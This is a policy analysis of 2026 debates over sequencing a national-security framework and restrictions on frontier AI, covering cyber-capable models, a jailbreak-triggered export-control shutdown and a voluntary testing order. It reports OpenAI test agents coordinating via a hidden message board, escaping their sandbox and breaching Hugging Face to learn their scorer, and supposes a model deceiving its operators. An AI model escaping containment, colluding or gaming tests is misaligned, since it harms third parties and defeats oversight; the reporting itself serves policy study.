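# Whether governments should set up a national-security framework for AI before restricting frontier development

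## What a national-security framework is, and the possible orders of framework and restriction

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do much of that work. A national-security framework is a standing government arrangement, run wholly or partly by security agencies, for testing and securing advanced AI, reporting incidents and responding to threats. A restriction is a binding government limit on the training, internal use or release of frontier AI, from a delay of one model to a general ban. During 2026 politicians, officials and the companies argued about which should come first, and about whether a good framework would make restriction unnecessary.

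### What forced the question in 2026

The argument became urgent on 7 April, when Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Anthropic held the model back from general release and gave access to eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others so that they could repair their own systems first.

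Some people took this for publicity, but a government laboratory had also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute thought would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended one. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. By mid-May, a newer version had completed the industrial simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and the company network attack in 6 of 10, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

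On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to the Treasury to warn them, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). The Trump administration had scrapped its predecessor's AI testing order on its first day in office, but by early May it was considering a formal role in vetting new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. In June it settled on a voluntary role.

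Then, in July, AI agents (systems that carry out long chains of actions by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with reduced safeguards and on virtual computers that had no direct route to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents exploited a shared software server, first to leave one another messages and then to get online. On 10 July they found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face. On 11 July they were running commands on its servers, and by 12 July they had administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

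METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that there were roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. The agents were trying to cheat on their test, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that they went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, focused on the week of 7 to 13 July, and left much of the reading to AI tools that they described as often unreliable. OpenAI also had the right to redact non-public information, though METR stated that the redactions had removed nothing else important to its conclusions.

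### The parts of a framework

Governments need testing to identify what to restrict. The developer knows its model best but also has a financial and reputational stake in the results, a difficulty that *The Law of Stop* (2026) calls the "epistemic conundrum" of AI. A government laboratory has less to lose from a bad result. Its testing of a model before release is called a pre-deployment review. However, test results quickly become outdated. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, the AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, shortened that to 4.7 months in February 2026, and then found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well ahead of even the faster rate. A legal threshold based on the November estimate would have needed rewriting by the spring.

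Unless model weights are secure, a restriction binds only the people who obey it. The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. After the July attack, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model chiefly responsible, which it could do because it had never released them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and nobody can recall them afterward, so a limit on such a model has to come before publication.

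Incident reporting gives officials the signal to act. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it had already gone to the police but did not know who was behind it (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams had seen agents posting on a message board and reaching the internet in late May, and that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board. A duty to report might have brought the May observation to the attention of someone outside the company, but such a duty would have to apply early to be useful. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), written with a government-led project in mind, recommends a wide buffer between the capabilities that developers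 must report and those that trigger a pause. California, New York and the European Union already require some reports, according to *The Law of Stop*, but none keeps a public register of incidents.

Emergency response deals with harm that a restriction comes too late to prevent. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) argues that states must decide well in advance who will act, and with what authority, resources and expertise. Officials got the warning out at the April meeting with the banks, but they had to improvise the meeting, and Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* treats this as a reason to establish a set procedure. China's Emergency Response Law provides a general template with four phases, which run from preventing and preparing for emergencies, through watching for signs of one and responding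 to it, to rebuilding afterwards. A Chinese standards committee has adopted a similar scheme for AI, though *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) finds that much of the technical work remains to be done.

A government needs legal authority to enforce a restriction, and how much American officials already have is disputed. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, thought that a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need a new statute. For parts of that system, they saw promise in older laws, including the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for steering industry towards defence needs, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, were more sceptical on the narrower question of whether the government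 could compel a company to submit its model for vetting. They concluded that the Defense Production Act was a poor fit and that courts would probably reject the use of emergency powers. They proposed instead a voluntary test of two or three weeks before release, with federal cyber-response money available if the test found an imminent danger. The June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), also takes a voluntary approach and rules out reading its model-testing section as authority for mandatory licensing.

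### Kinds of restriction

The mildest restriction is to hold back a model's release. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview voluntarily, so its decision was not a restriction in the strict sense. A government imposes this restriction when it legally forbids a developer to release a model before a review is complete. Pre-deployment review is therefore a restriction if the developer has to wait for the result, but it can otherwise be part of a framework without restricting anyone.

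Limits on internal use also cover models that a company has not released. The model behind the attack on Hugging Face was for OpenAI's own research, so a rule about releases would not have applied to it. A limit on internal use might forbid a company from running such a model with reduced safeguards, or with any connection to the outside world, until the company has met certain conditions.

A halt to training prevents the creation of a more capable model. The July events offer some support for acting at this stage, because the agents had begun leaving messages for one another during training runs in May, and OpenAI found that the training had reinforced some of this behaviour. OpenAI, again by choice, paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

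At the far end is a general ban, which covers every developer and may be permanent.

A restriction of any of these kinds can be a pause or a slowdown. A pause stops a defined kind of AI work until a set date or until someone meets a condition. A slowdown reduces the pace of frontier development without stopping it. Advocates of a slowdown in the industry call it "pacing". They include the company heads whose calls for one in September 2026 are the subject of NPR's *A roundtable on the rapid acceleration of AI*.

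### Four positions on the order

An invented case shows how the positions differ. A company called Tarn finishes a model in March and plans to release it in May. In Tarn's own tests, the model took over a water utility's control software without human help in four out of ten attempts. No law covers the model, and no government office has examined it.

Framework first is the position that no pause or slowdown should begin until a national-security framework exists. Its supporters would spend the spring hiring testers, writing reporting rules and drafting a response plan, and would leave Tarn unrestricted in the meantime. If the office opens in December, repeats Tarn's test and gets the same result, it can order a stop based on evidence that Tarn can contest. But by then the model will have been in public use for seven months, and if Tarn published the weights in May, the order cannot undo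 their release.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) comes closest to a theory of the framework-first position. It proposes that the world build an "Off Switch" (the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand) before any "Halt" (a global moratorium). One can accept this advice to prepare early and still think that some limits should start before the preparations are complete.

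Restriction first means limiting development now and lifting the limit once a framework exists. Tarn would have to stop in March, and so would every rival above the same threshold, including those whose models have never broken into anything. They would all have to wait for a regulator to be created and write its rules. The public would be protected from the first day, but the threshold is crude, and if the legislature never creates the regulator, the temporary limit would stay in place indefinitely. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants a pause of this type while Congress sets up an agency, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*.

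Those who favour doing both at once want one law to create the oversight and the power to restrict. If such a law were in force by March, the new office could demand access to Tarn's model, test it in April and suspend the release until Tarn had dealt with the problem. This approach depends on the law passing in time, because until then Tarn faces neither a test nor a limit. The Frontier Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, takes this approach. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would combine audits of AI developers with a power for the commerce secretary to suspend a company's work over "imminent catastrophic risk".

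"Framework instead" is the position that a framework makes a pause or slowdown unnecessary. In this case, the office tests Tarn's model, warns the water utilities, helps them repair their software and checks that Tarn can switch the model off. The release goes ahead in May or a few weeks later, and Tarn's next training run starts on schedule. Representatives Brett Guthrie, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, took roughly this view in October 2026. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that both ruled out slowing development and wanted developers to maintain a "kill switch" for systems that go wrong. Shutting down one system in an emergency restricts that system without slowing the field as a whole.

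"Framework first" and "framework instead" are easy to confuse because both leave Tarn free in March while officials build the framework. They differ in December, when the test confirms the danger: supporters of "framework first" will now accept a stop, but supporters of "framework instead" still will not. A separate claim, that restriction is wrong in any case, does not depend on a framework. Guthrie's argument that a pause could leave the United States behind China is of this type, since it would be just as strong after a framework opened. A politician who gives only that reason has not said that a framework must come first.

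### Why the order matters

A framework with no power to restrict may act too late. In July, the agents went from running their first commands on Hugging Face's servers to having administrator-level access in about a day. An office that could only test models and collect reports would have learned of the attack afterwards, and a review limited to models awaiting release would have missed it. The strongest evidence on the other side is OpenAI's calculation that the monitoring system it had in place by August would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. If so, a safeguard could have prevented the attack without a slowdown. But this is OpenAI's retrospective estimate of its own tool, and the company still thought it necessary to pause some training while it improved its defences.

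A restriction without a framework has different problems, including enforcement. To enforce a limit on training, a government must be able to find the large collections of chips used for it and learn what they are doing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours a global pause and makes it depend on technical containment, means of tracing the hardware, and a regulator with authority over both. Between countries, the problem is verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping to an agreed limit instead of taking its word.

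The restriction may also be arbitrary. Officials who have no tests of their own must act on someone else's claim about a model, and a company ordered to comply without published criteria cannot tell what to fix. American officials came close to this in June 2026, when they used export-control law to force Anthropic to take commercially deployed AI offline over a claimed "jailbreak", a way around its safeguards. In *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, the law firm Spencer Fane objected that customers had no prior notice and that the government followed no formal process.

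## The 18-day withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations to help them defend computer systems. By Friday night Anthropic had shut off both for every user, because the Commerce Department had barred it from giving any foreign national access without a licence. The controls lasted 18 days. President Trump had signed an order on voluntary testing of such models ten days before, but his officials used export-control law to stop these two.

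### From a warning to a shutdown

The warning came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, sells access to its models and competes with it. Amazon's researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about this, and they encouraged him to take the matter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Unnamed sources told Fortune (2026) that Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's.

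Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials then spent about 24 hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*. The two sides disagree about what happened. David Sacks, formerly the administration's AI adviser, wrote that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)). In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official claimed that the company had said Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic told the same outlet that there was no retreat, that the company never refused to fix anything, and that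 the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Most of these sources were anonymous and all had a stake in the dispute, so it is still unclear whether Anthropic got a real chance to fix the flaw.

The timing of the order is better established. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)).

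### The legal power

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department sends these fairly regularly about sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Those letters usually concern particular buyers, but this one covered every destination and every "foreign person" wherever located, according to the text printed in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). It applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. It did not apply to American users at home, but they lost access too because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

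*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out two legal grounds for the controls. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

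The department was stretching both. It had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also concluded, in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, that using software remotely without receiving a copy is not an export. A person in Toronto who types a question to Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests the department did not already have that power. Still, Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' offensive abilities gave the fear of foreign military use some factual basis.

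Lutnick mentioned that fear in his letter, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), but Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics. The law also fitted the problem badly, because a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a Chinese intelligence officer, and the letter's terms would have let the American keep access.

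Legion, a litigation-software start-up that used Fable 5 and had staff in Canada, sued the US on 23 June over losing access to the model (The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026)). It dropped the case once access returned, so the courts did not decide whether the order was lawful. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* names three of the firm's lawyers as Legion's counsel, so the firm's criticism of the order comes from one side of the dispute.

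### How serious the flaw was

Anthropic's first statement described the technique as asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration the company reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 June, disclosed that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The first statement had left this out.

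Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit. If those results are right, the shutdown did very little to hinder attackers, who could have used a model that was still on sale.

The official version was much more alarming. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. The two accounts cannot both be true of the same technique. Test results support Anthropic's account, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in restoring its product. The company also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that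 they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI's findings would be the best evidence available if CAISI published them.

### Restoration and the damage in between

On 26 June Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 from the controls for a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff, but Fable 5 stayed restricted. Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupts more harmless coding work than before. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

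*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the letter of 30 June set three conditions. Anthropic had to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

The withdrawal mostly hurt customers who had done nothing wrong. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Martijn Rasser, 2026) reports that Legion told the court that losing access was making its business less viable. Some of the customers worked in cyber defence. Fortune (2026) counted about 200 firms with access to Mythos through Anthropic's security programme in early June, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described allied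 countries' cyber capabilities as "stunted" by the withdrawal. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut them off a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to have its own AI.

### What the government has not disclosed

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what tests the order was based on, whether other public models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide whether to restore access and by what criteria.

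Five weeks after the models returned, Rasser still considered it unclear what exactly Amazon had found and whether any third party had confirmed it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House hearing in July that the order rested on "our evaluation" of the risks and not on a phone call (S&P Global (2026)). When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, which leaves open whether CAISI had examined Amazon's technique before the letter went out. Kessler would not confirm or deny that Jassy had called.

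The reasons for lifting the controls are also unclear. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* objects that the administration never explained the decision or said what had changed to make the model safe. Anthropic's description of its classifier partly explains this. But the 26 June letter also refers to a commitment to work on "protocols and standards", and Axios noted that Lutnick did not elaborate. Officials also did not explain why they controlled Fable 5 but not its competitors.

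The government did not publish its reasons for the June order, and some observers took it for a continuation of an earlier fight. In February and March, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on how its models could be used. Sacks denied any connection between the two decisions. A federal judge later called the evidence for the designation "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026)), but that case concerned only the earlier decision and does not establish the motive in June. In September Lutnick said that the government now trusted Anthropic: "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side" (Axios' *Lutnick* (2026)). Another developer could hardly tell from this what it would have to do.

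### Whether officials had only two options

The June events give an argument to those who want a framework set up before any restrictions. They can argue that without thresholds, a procedure, graduated steps or an appeal, officials faced with a suspect model can only do nothing or shut it off. Officials will therefore respond too weakly at first and then overreact.

This overstates what happened in June. Officials did take intermediate steps without a new statute. They asked for a voluntary fix or withdrawal, later let trusted partners use Mythos 5, and finally lifted the controls on conditions. The problem was that the partial measures came two weeks after the total one, and that the parties invented them in private negotiations. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) suggests a milder option that was available on the first day,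 which was to tell the company about the jailbreak in confidence and give it a fixed period to repair it, as software security researchers already do. The administration could adopt a protocol for this on its own, so the response was all-or-nothing partly by choice.

Officials had no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic acknowledged that no standard existed for when a government should act, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could learn of it. On the first criterion, the Amazon technique would score near zero by Anthropic's account and very high by the account in Fox Business, so the scale would settle little without an independent test.

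### Rasser's graduated response

Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project and has been an executive at two AI start-ups, wants Congress to set up an independent review agency with a range of remedies. The table gives his four findings and the response to each. The requirements in the last column are derived from the agency he describes and from the difficulties in June, since he does not list them step by step.

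| Finding | Response | What the response would need |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch, then monitoring | An agreed severity scale and a retest of the patch |
| Moderate help to people misusing the model | Conditional deployment, narrower access, more logging | A comparison with other available models, and checks on who the users are |
| A high-risk capability whose safeguards users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access, required repairs | Legal power to restrict, criteria for trusted users and a deadline |
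| An acute national security threat | An emergency order, a classified review and escalation to other agencies | An emergency statute, cleared staff, secure computing and access to a court |

The agency would normally review a model for 30 days before release, with outside validation and written findings. If a credible and acute threat appeared, it could conduct an emergency review in 72 hours and then issue a temporary order. Independent experts would have to validate the finding, and the agency would have to issue a written determination within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof throughout, and an order would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines.

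Rasser separates evaluating a model from the authority to act on the result, and thinks Congress must provide both. Officials with an evaluator but no authority would resort to export controls again, while officials with authority but no evaluator could impose remedies based on an unchecked claim. He would build the agency around CAISI, which has done more than 40 evaluations but has only about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million since 2024. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped version would cost $84 million a year.

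Rasser answers doubts that a frontier model could be reviewed in 72 hours by saying that the agency would only be checking a specific claim against measurements it already had from the pre-release review. To keep AI companies from controlling their own regulator, he proposes fixed leadership terms, public findings, competing evaluators, and funding from Congress instead of industry fees. He also points out that in June a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary set off the shutdown. This is a good argument against the present system, but it does not show that his safeguards would work.

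The proposal has weaknesses in the June case that he does not discuss. A review before release would probably not have prevented the episode. The American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had already helped to test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours, and Amazon's technique still reached the White House two days after launch. The deadlines might not have shortened the shutdown either. If the agency had classed the finding as an acute threat, it could have kept an emergency order in place for up to 30 days before giving its written reasons, and the actual controls lasted 18 days. Customers would have been better off only if the agency had put the jailbreak on a lower step. Whether it would have done so depends on the disputed evidence. The proposal would more reliably have produced a written finding that Anthropic could challenge in court.

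Rasser wants one act of Congress to create both the reviewer for individual models and the emergency power over them, so he too is not asking for the framework to come first. His article takes no view on whether a general pause or slowdown should wait for his agency. Third Way similarly calls for mandatory review before release. Lawfare published a more guarded version of the complaint, which said that an arbitrary process with unknown standards is unlikely to make anyone reliably safer, but that a licensing regime could also damage the American industry in its competition with China.

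### Restriction without a framework

One can also read the June withdrawal as evidence that a government does not need a framework before it restricts a model. Officials heard of the jailbreak on Thursday, and the model was withdrawn by Friday night. They had no AI statute, no published threshold and no agency of the kind Rasser wants. "Is informed" letters do not require formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, as Kessler told the House hearing, so Lutnick did not have to wait for their approval. The order also got results. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards and promised the government expanded early access to future models. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

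Kessler appeared to draw this lesson himself. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could compel the next company to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal". He expected more rules on model releases, but he also told the committee he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

The withdrawal is strong evidence that restriction is possible without a framework, but weaker evidence that existing powers are enough in general. Anthropic obeyed at once, and the one lawsuit described here ended before a judge could decide whether it had to, so a developer that refused might win. The order also depended on Anthropic keeping the model on computers that it controlled. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, a letter sent three days after release could not have recalled it. Lutnick could act within a day partly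 because he published no finding that anyone could check, and that is the main reason outsiders can't tell whether the order was justified. Supporters of setting up a framework first can fairly say that governments restrict badly without one.

The withdrawal also does not show that governments could stop training. The order limited who could use two finished models. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the company trained its new classifier while the controls were in force. Some of its foreign researchers may have worked more slowly without access, and Mayer Brown warns that on a broad reading the same reasoning could require licences for foreign employees who develop AI systems. But American staff training a model on American computers are not exporting anything, so Lutnick's legal argument would be hard to apply to them. Millions of people could tell within hours that Fable 5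 had gone, but a training run has no public users, so compliance would be harder to see.

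## The White House's voluntary testing framework of 2026

While Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was using export controls against Anthropic, other officials were writing a framework for testing frontier models before release. President Trump had ordered it on 2 June, and the agencies finished it by 1 August. Developers can voluntarily use it to show the government a new model. The White House had not published the text by early November, so outsiders know the framework mainly from Trump's order.

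### The cancelled signing

In May, officials still disagreed about how far to go. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying whether future AI models should go through an approval process before release, "just like an FDA drug". Other officials, including the White House chief of staff, quickly played this down, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*, and Hassett later denied that anyone wanted a "giant new bureaucracy". David Sacks argued that the American labs were not the real problem. He expected Chinese and other models to have advanced hacking abilities within about six months, and wanted the government to start hardening its systems. His argument supports building defences but gives no reason to restrict American companies afterwards, so it is closer to treating a framework as a substitute for restrictions than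 as a first step towards them.

Officials also fought over who should do the testing. An industry source told Axios that the choice was between the Commerce Department and the security agencies. CAISI, Commerce's testing office, announced new agreements to test frontier models, but took down the web page days later on unexplained instructions.

Trump called off the signing of a first version of the order in May, shortly before it was due. He worried that it would weaken American companies' lead over China, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*. That version gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, and the signed order allows up to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order also added the commerce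 secretary to the officials who must be consulted, but left the security agencies and the Treasury in charge.

The review could still be useful after the cut. Rasser proposes 30 days for a normal review by his agency, and Ball and Frazier suggested only two or three weeks. The Congressional Research Service, which advises American legislators, warns in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the period may be too short to identify risks. But more time would not guarantee that a review finds them. Amazon quickly got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, even though they had been heavily tested.

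### What the order sets up

Executive Order 14409 applies to any "covered frontier model" but does not define the term. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects military networks, sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it, after consulting the national cyber director and others. The threshold is based on how well a model can hack, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the order.

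The benchmarks are classified. The threshold is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The Federation of American Scientists, in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, notes that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. This lets the NSA raise or lower the threshold quickly as models improve, but no second body can catch a mistake.

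A developer that takes part can go through three steps:

1. It asks the government whether a model it is developing is covered.
2. If so, it gives officials access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect its secrets.
3. It works with officials to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

In the text printed in the Federal Register, the 30 days end when the developer gives the model to its trusted partners. News reports usually described them as ending with the public release, but that can come later, leaving more than 30 days for repairs.

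The order gives officials no power to delay a release if the tests go badly. It also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This clause limits only what officials can do under that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Lutnick could therefore demand an export licence from Anthropic ten days later without breaching the order. That episode gave a company deciding in July whether to volunteer a model reason to wonder what would happen if it refused. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the withdrawal affects industry compliance.

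Outside lawyers advising companies expected the voluntary system to grow. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray called it "voluntary in form" but drew attention to the institutions it creates. Another firm, Skadden, wrote in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that it could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. The administration has not described the framework as a first step towards restriction.

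Most of the order's other tasks concern defence. The Treasury, with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had 30 days to form a clearinghouse, now called Gold Eagle, that coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms them and helps distribute fixes. CISA also had to issue directives for protecting civilian government networks and make security tools available to organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These measures would help defend against any capable model, including a Chinese one that no American reviewer had seen. However, the order provides no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service.

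The government's civilian testers were also in a poor position to do more. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to an Associated Press (AP) report published in Spanish by América TeVé as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. It hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement left after a few months. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its AI safety reports. In the autumn, two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that the White House would alter or suppress findings, while others thought the move might bring CAISI more influence and money. The NSA's classified work may be in better shape, but the public cannot check.

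### The memorandum on military and intelligence use

On 5 June Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which covers AI used by the armed forces and intelligence agencies and replaces a Biden administration memorandum. Agencies must revise their purchasing procedures within 120 days so that they can adopt the most advanced models quickly, and they must buy from several suppliers. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) requires their contracts or other arrangements to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

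Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* that the ban on unapproved shutdowns grew out of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The ban also affects later restrictions. If a developer discovers after delivery that its model deceives its operators, the developer can withdraw the model from ordinary customers on its own authority, but it needs the government's approval to switch off the military's copy. The officials who give that approval may be relying on the model themselves.

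The memorandum includes some parts of a framework that the order leaves out. By early October, defence and intelligence officials had to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. Other officials had to plan secure computing facilities and a test range. Agencies also had to offer willing companies help protecting their models, through threat intelligence, joint exercises, staff vetting and better data-centre security. This could make it harder for a foreign government to steal a model's weights. The memorandum also defines "AI incident response", but its public text does not assign responsibility for it. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may do so.

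Observers disagreed about whether these measures were cautious. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, pointed to the new testing requirements, while Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift "from cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accused the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. Nguyen thought the memorandum required speed and safeguards together, and the deadlines partly support this reading, since the new purchasing procedures and testing methods were both due in 120 days. But the tests apply to systems the government uses, and the memorandum does not limit what companies may build or sell to anyone else.

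### Cairncross's argument against regulation

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who coordinated work on the framework, defended its voluntary design on 4 August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. He said a regulatory regime would "strangle growth, development, and innovation" and would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was completed. CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026) reports that he wanted a flexible structure in which industry and government share information, so that they could adapt and repair the damage quickly after a breach.

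Cairncross rejected regulation altogether and offered cooperation in its place, which again is close to "framework instead". He did not say that a pause should wait for a framework. His separate objection about growth would apply even to a regulation that never went out of date.

He was right that technical rules become outdated quickly, as the AI Security Institute found when new models' hacking ability grew faster than it had estimated. But Trump's executive order shows one way to deal with this, by leaving the NSA director to set the threshold, and Congress could give an agency the same freedom in a binding law. Requirements to report break-ins or let government testers examine models would become outdated more slowly still, because they don't depend on how good models are at hacking.

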